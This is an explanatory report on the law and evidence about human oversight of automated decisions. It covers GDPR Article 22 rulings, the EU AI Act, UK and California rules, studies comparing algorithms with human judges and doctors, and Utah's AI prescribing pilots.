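The first legal rules on human oversight are older than almost all of the evidence about overseers. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces them to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing. Legislators have since used two models. One gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by a machine alone. The other gives organisations a duty to build systems that people can oversee and to staff that oversight properly. A bank in the EU that uses a lending model must respect the right now and will probably have to comply with the duty from December 2027.

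### A right not to face a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Organisations can still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore doesn't always require a person to review a decision before it takes effect. If a bank could show that it needed automated decisions to make loan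 contracts, it could refuse applicants automatically and involve an officer only when someone objected.

If decisions are reviewed only on request, most mistakes go uncorrected unless many people ask. The model in this report's first example flagged 200 borrowers, 120 of whom would have repaid. If one in twenty of the 200 asked for a review, an officer would see ten cases and could correct at most ten of the 120 mistakes.

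#### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether an agency that only supplies a score takes a decision under Article 22. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

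The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the Court had instead accepted that SCHUFA made no decision, perhaps nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed an explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

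The Court considered what determined the result, even though the lender formally made the decision, but it set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. Counting how often lenders refuse people with low scores wouldn't be enough to set one, because a careful loan officer who never saw the score might refuse most of the same people. The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. That gap doesn't arise when a bank builds its own model, so the bank's case would more likely depend on what its officers do before they sign.

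#### What an explanation must contain

A second ruling concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that the company making such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Providing only the algorithm isn't enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

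"Actually applied" comes close to requiring that an explanation be faithful to the model. One version of the Shapley method, described earlier, attributes part of the decision to an applicant's total debts even when the model ignores them. A bank that sent applicants only that explanation would probably not meet the requirement, even if they found it clear. The Court's suggestion about different data is easier to carry out, since the bank can change a figure and run the model again.

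### The UK's replacement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally take significant decisions about people by automated means alone, provided they have safeguards in place. They must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the decisions, and give them access to human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

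The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires people to consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). With Parliament's approval, ministers can declare by regulation that particular cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November.

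The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official with an override button who never pressed it would apparently satisfy that test, but might not satisfy the one for banks.

Many organisations may not meet even the ordinary test. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO found many employers who automate recruitment are probably taking solely automated decisions. If so, they owe applicants the safeguards for such decisions, whether or not they realise it.

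### What separates involvement from a signature

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's review process counted as human involvement. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. According to Uber, software flagged the cases, but specialists investigated them, and two specialists had to agree before a permanent deactivation. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that Uber hadn't shown that the specialists' part was much more than symbolic.

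In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had failed to tell drivers about them. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings, suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud and closed some permanently when ratings stayed low (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). Uber is appealing and says its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

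Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, proposes three tests of a real review. The reviewer must have the authority to reach a different outcome, and use it often enough to prove they can. They must see why the system flagged this particular person. They must also have the time, training and standing to disagree.

The second and third tests are easy to apply. A regulator can work out from a timesheet that an officer who signs two hundred refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The first test is less reliable, because an officer who carefully checks a very accurate model will seldom overrule it, while a careless officer could pass by overruling the model at random. A bank that wanted better evidence could check how the overridden cases turned out, or plant known errors to see whether officers catch them.

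#### California's test: corroboration

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, specifies what the reviewer has to do. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss staff (text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer who relies "primarily" on one for these decisions must direct a person to corroborate the output. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

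An employer who goes ahead must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. If someone shows in legal proceedings that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system, so keeping poor records of reviews is risky. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but courts can also award punitive damages.

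Corroboration demands more than approval, because the reviewer has to find support for the output, not just no objection to it. But the law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a delivery company's software flags a courier for faking deliveries, based on location data from a faulty phone. A manager who rereads that data will find that it supports the allegation. The manager could instead get independent evidence by calling the customers, who may confirm that the parcels arrived, but the law permits either method.

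### A duty to build and staff oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

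- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The developer must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that develops its own lending model has both sets of duties.

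The AI Act's model has an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer to escape it. Under the AI Act, the bank keeps its duties even if a person signs each refusal. The Act also gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even if a person made it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches 40% of false matches, together they catch 64%, because only 36% get past both (0.6 × 0.6). If each also wrongly rejects 3% of true matches, together they reject about 6%. The gain shrinks if both people look at the same blurred photograph, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

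Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five requirements. Professionals in a European Commission experiment followed a discriminatory model as readily as a fair one, even after a warning. Article 14 also doesn't set a success rate for overseers or specify how to measure whether oversight is effective.

#### The dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, including those used in lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to its preamble, the dates were moved because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

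If a bank puts a lending model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the bank significantly changes its design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The postponement therefore gives private firms a reason to launch a model early and then leave its design alone, even if overseers find problems with it.

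The European Union also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. Article 26 will impose stricter duties on organisations regarding the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Green's objection: the law assumes what it should test

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require oversight to be meaningful. Green argues that all of these depend on people reliably judging an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes, which people mostly can't do.

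The policies could then make things worse. An agency that might have had to abandon a flawed or controversial algorithm can adopt it and point to the official who makes the final decision. The official's role reassures people but gives them little protection, and it makes the agency and its supplier harder to hold to account.

Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. If a public lender tested its oversight and found that officers overturned more correct decisions than wrong ones, it would have to either try something else, such as sending officers only the borderline cases, or show that their review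 had some other benefit.

Green's first claim is a little too strong as a general rule, given the Danish recruiters and the minority of judges who appear to have improved on an algorithm. But those exceptions support the proposal, because they suggest that oversight works under some conditions and that an agency should find out whether its own oversight meets them. A more serious problem is that people may check more carefully during a test than after six months of routine, so the agency would have to repeat the test. The requirement also applies only to algorithms. Officials who decide without one have usually passed no such test, so a strict rule could protect a worse procedure just because it is older.

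### Who takes the blame

Another danger, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues, is that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

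One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many people blamed the operators, who had made serious mistakes, but misleading information in the control room had contributed to those mistakes.

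A loan officer's signature could also protect a bank from blame. If the bank gives an officer two minutes per case and a newspaper later reports a series of unjust refusals, the bank can truthfully reply that an officer approved every one. A law that requires only a person's approval helps create that defence.

Supporters of legal duties can reply that a law can also put the blame on developers and organisations instead of individual reviewers. The AI Act places its duties on developers and on the organisations that use their systems, and lets regulators fine them. The GDPR holds the organisation responsible, which is why the Dutch authority fined Uber and not its reviewers. A bank that has to prove its officers had enough time, training and authority has a financial reason to provide them. Nobody yet knows how well this will work under Article 14, and the ICO's findings on recruitment, years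 after the GDPR took effect, suggest that a rule alone isn't enough.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows what such a duty might change. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US crash investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A duty to staff oversight properly would have given a regulator grounds to question that decision at the time.

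## If AI decides more accurately, why keep people in charge?

Rules that require human oversight assume that a person should have the last word on important decisions. But suppose a bank's model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers do, even when the officers can consult the model. If the bank leaves the officers in charge, it will turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more people who will default. In a court or a hospital, people may lose their freedom or their lives because of the extra mistakes. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge has to explain why those mistakes are acceptable.

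### The case for letting the formula decide

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl started a long dispute with a book that compared two ways of making predictions about people. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as a person's informal judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Both can start from the same information, including an interviewer's ratings, so a formula can still draw on people's impressions and replaces only the last step, in which someone weighs the information.

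*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction, which relies on expert judgement. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%. In roughly half of the studies the two did about equally well, which is still a reason to use the formula, since it usually costs less than an expert.

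Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his best-known example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the equation. But people who can override a formula rarely limit themselves to cases this clear.

People are also inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed on the same case by more than three and a half years on average. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan says that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same.

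Consistency can matter more than being right on average. If we judge estimates by their mean squared error, then

error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose an officer's estimates of default risk are right on average but scatter by 4 percentage points, while a model's are always 3 points too high. The officer's error is 0² + 4² = 16 and the model's is 3² + 0² = 9, so the model does better despite its bias. Automation isn't the only cure, however. If four officers judged each application independently and the bank averaged their estimates, the noise term would fall to 16/4 = 4 and the officers would beat the model. They would also take four times as long.

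#### The bail study

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 758,000 such decisions in New York City. They trained a model on defendants judges had released and tested it on others. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to return to court.

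In one simulation, letting the model choose which defendants to release cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. Failure to appear in court was the only risk that New York law let judges consider.

Judges can notice things that may be missing from a model's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). But a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness can also sway the decision, so judges do better than a model only if this extra information helps more than the distractions hurt. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model to imitate the judges. That model did better than the judges, which suggests that, on average, judges made worse decisions when they departed from their usual pattern.

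#### Doctors with and without a language model

In a 2025 *Nature* study by Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google, twenty clinicians worked through 302 difficult published cases and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Their lists included the right diagnosis 34% of the time without help and 52% of the time with help from a language model. The model's own lists included it 59% of the time. The model was already old when the study appeared, and current ones are much stronger. But the cases were written descriptions, and somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to report, so the result covers only part of a doctor's job.

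### What "more accurate" takes for granted

Showing that AI decides more accurately than people requires an agreed outcome to compare their decisions with. The medical cases had a known diagnosis, and New York law specified what bail judges should predict, but many decisions have no such outcome.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. AI has advanced rapidly on the former, but in one of their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test, so they aren't describing a permanent limit. They also don't want to protect existing practice for its own sake, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they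 regard as safer than human drivers.

The argument from accuracy applies most clearly when the outcome is easy to check, such as whether a defendant comes back to court. It is harder to check how many years an offender deserves in prison, and until people agree on what sentencing is for, there may be no right answer for either a judge or a model to reach.

#### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers know what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. A bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem for defendants by using the fact that New York assigned cases more or less at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others.

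To illustrate the method with invented numbers, lenient judges hear 1,000 cases and strict judges hear another 1,000. The cases are assigned at random, so the two groups of defendants should be much alike.

| | Released | Fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 140 |
| Lenient judges' releases, minus the 100 the model rates riskiest | 800 | 120 |

The lenient judges released all 900 people in the first row, so we know whether each of them appeared in court and don't have to guess what anyone in jail would have done. Jailing the 100 whom the model rated riskiest would have matched the strict judges' release rate with 20 fewer failures to appear.

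It also holds the release rate fixed, because a judge can always reduce crime by jailing more people. If the model had jailed more people than the judges did, a lower crime rate wouldn't have shown that it predicted better.

But the method can test only the choice of whom else to jail, not whether the model would be right to release the 100 people whom even the lenient judges jailed. For simulations that release such people, including the two with the largest gains, the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from that of similar defendants whom judges had released. Those estimates may be wrong if a judge jailed someone for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

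A lender could fill this gap by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse and recording who repays. The lender would lose some money, but it would learn how often its model refuses people who would repay, which it can't learn from old loans.

#### Aims the score leaves out

A judge who seems to predict badly may have a different goal. The model predicts only missed court dates, but judges might care most about violent crime or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by measuring other outcomes in their simulations. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

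This answers the objection only for aims that can be measured with court records. A judge may also release a defendant because a child at home depends on them, or because they would lose their job after a week in jail. The data don't include such reasons, so a judge who acted on them would appear to have made a mistake. The measured outcomes also have the faults described earlier, since an arrest is only a proxy for a crime.

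The model in the study was also a simulation, and the tools courts use are weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most rely on older statistical methods. Researchers often score these tools by how often they rate a person who goes on to offend or miss court as a greater risk than a person who doesn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the six pretrial tools in one review scored between 64% and 73%. Judges who override such tools aren't always to blame for disappointing results, because following the Public Safety Assessment more closely would probably have done harm. A court can't assume its own tool would deliver the gains in the simulation.

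### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if the model passes all these tests, people might still want a human to decide, for reasons that have little to do with the number of mistakes.

One reason is that people want somebody to be accountable for a bad decision, but a company can be accountable for decisions that no person made individually. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft rules for medical AI that Utah's AI policy office published in November 2026. Under the draft, if a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue for malpractice.

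Keeping a person's name on a decision can make it less clear who is responsible. The company Doctronic runs a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions. In later phases the AI will decide alone, but Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber. The company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for any problems, so a doctor may be held responsible for a decision the AI made.

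Liability can also distort the judgement it is supposed to encourage. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided against the radiologist. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but only 48.8% did among people who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects a jury to react like this has a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong.

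A second reason is that people need a way to contest mistakes about themselves. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only when one conscientious person looked into it. A better formula won't correct errors in the records it uses. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules on how organisations design and test their systems.

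People may also want to be heard before anyone decides. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They think this argument overlooks the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

Experiments on perceived fairness partly support this view, but the results depend on the task. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, people judged algorithms to be as fair as managers at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) found that people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI's procedure included a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. People may therefore value human judges partly for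 the chance to speak and to understand the result.

Such ratings could change as people get used to AI. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may one day call for governments to replace human decision-makers with AI. The ratings also measure only perceived fairness.

The last reason is that in a democracy, the public and its representatives have a claim to decide what the system should aim for. In the bail simulation, the same model could be used to reduce crime, to jail fewer people, or to do some of both. No prediction can settle which to choose. Legislators and voters have a claim to make that choice even if they would be bad at predicting who will return to court.

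### Huq's argument against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that these reasons don't generally add up to a right to have a person decide. The argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have plenty of past data, such as those on welfare, bail and sentencing, but not most trials.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, and wider harm to society. None of them justifies the right in general, partly because human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem. People design the model and choose its data, and human minds can be opaque too. Someone who demands a human decision is therefore asking for a person to be involved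 at a particular time, usually after the machine has considered their case.

Insisting on human decisions can also do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that predicted very accurately which homes had defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents, and the people who took over found defective pipes far less often. The residents were entitled to a say in how the city chose where to dig, but some households presumably waited longer for safe pipes because the city dropped the tool.

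Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The right would cover due process, privacy and discrimination, so "well-calibrated" means more here than the formula for calibration within groups. But a loan applicant can't tell from a single refusal whether a model is well calibrated. They would need statistics on thousands of other people, which only the lender or a regulator has, so the right would mean little without audits.

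Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finds that the European version of this right has failed on every count, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. While Huq would improve the machine's decision, Adam-Prassl wants people to keep some power over it, and argues that the law should protect their agency in other ways, not only by keeping humans in the loop.

### Three ways to divide the work

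A bank could have a person approve each decision, handle only appeals and exceptions, or set the model's aims and audit its results. Suppose its model decides 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000. Of the refused applicants, 100 appeal. The model also refers 500 applications with missing or unusual records to a person. An audit uses a random sample of 400.

| A person | Cases examined | Time at ten minutes each |
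|---|---|---|
| Approves each decision | 10,000 | 1,667 hours |
| Handles appeals and exceptions | 600 | 100 hours |
| Audits a sample | 400 | 67 hours |

If a person must approve each decision, an error in any applicant's case can be corrected before it does harm. This improves accuracy only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce by overturning correct decisions, and reviewing every case takes time, which puts reviewers under pressure to rush.

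AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to use AI in unemployment benefit appeals to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The AI drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee reviews it. A referee who agrees can sign the draft, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Disagreeing therefore takes more work and attracts more attention, so the process does little to encourage independent judgement.

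Under Utah's draft rules, much of what organisations might call approval wouldn't count as a review. A clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and have the authority to change or reject it. A review wouldn't count if the clinician had too many outputs or too little time to judge them, or if the output went ahead unless the clinician stopped it.

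Appeals direct reviewers' time to cases where somebody has a complaint and perhaps new information. They suit errors like the one in Catherine Taylor's background check. But they depend on people knowing that they can appeal and having the energy to do it, and people don't appeal errors in their favour, such as a loan they shouldn't have received. Having the model refer unusual cases to a person helps catch some of the errors that appeals miss, although it won't refer a case that it gets wrong with complete confidence.

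Audits can find patterns that no appeal would reveal, such as a hospital algorithm that uses cost as a measure of need. If auditors find 20 wrong decisions in a sample of 400 loan decisions, the model's error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. But only those 20 decisions are corrected, and by then the applicants may have lost the house they wanted to buy. Auditors also need a way to tell which decisions were wrong, and for refused applicants this may mean lending to some of them at random. An agency could use the same audits to test whether its human reviewers help, as Green's institutional proposal would require.

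The reasons for involving people call for different arrangements. Democratic authority over aims requires people to choose the target and the cut-off, but not to sign each refusal. For people to contest a decision, someone must hear appeals. Neither an appeal nor an audit can fully replace a hearing for someone who wants to be heard before the decision. In the example above, the bank could combine an audit with appeals in 167 hours, a tenth of the time that full approval takes.

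### Reducing review in stages: Utah's acne pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 moves from one arrangement to another as it goes along. An AI system from Nolla Health, a start-up, writes initial prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

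- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
- In a second stage of 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample each week.

People also handle exceptions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly, and that a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working or the patient needs anything other than a cream or gel. The AI treats only adults without severe acne and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Mistakes will usually be minor and reversible, so this is a sensible place to try lighter review.

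Under Utah's draft rules, only the first stage would count as meaningful review, because the rules exclude checking a sample and checking after the output has reached the patient. Systems in the later stages would be allowed only under temporary agreements with the state, like the one Nolla already has. That agreement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months, states that Utah does not endorse the technology, and bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm.

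If physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding none among 600 patients would lower that limit to about 0.5%. Nolla had earlier tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and it states that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is weaker evidence if the clinicians saw the AI's choice before making their own, and the disagreements could be matters of taste or serious errors.

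Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, would like the programme to cover patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, which discusses the Doctronic pilot, Michelle Mello warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which people agree to one use of AI in medicine and soon find that they have accepted a much larger one.

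Utah's medical licensing board has already objected to the pace. In April 2026 it urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledges in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. However, members of the board helped develop the acne pilot.

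Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed. Before Utah extends this approach to riskier treatments, it could ask for a stronger test. Physicians could prescribe for a random share of patients without seeing the AI's choice, and a second group could judge both prescriptions without knowing which came from the AI.
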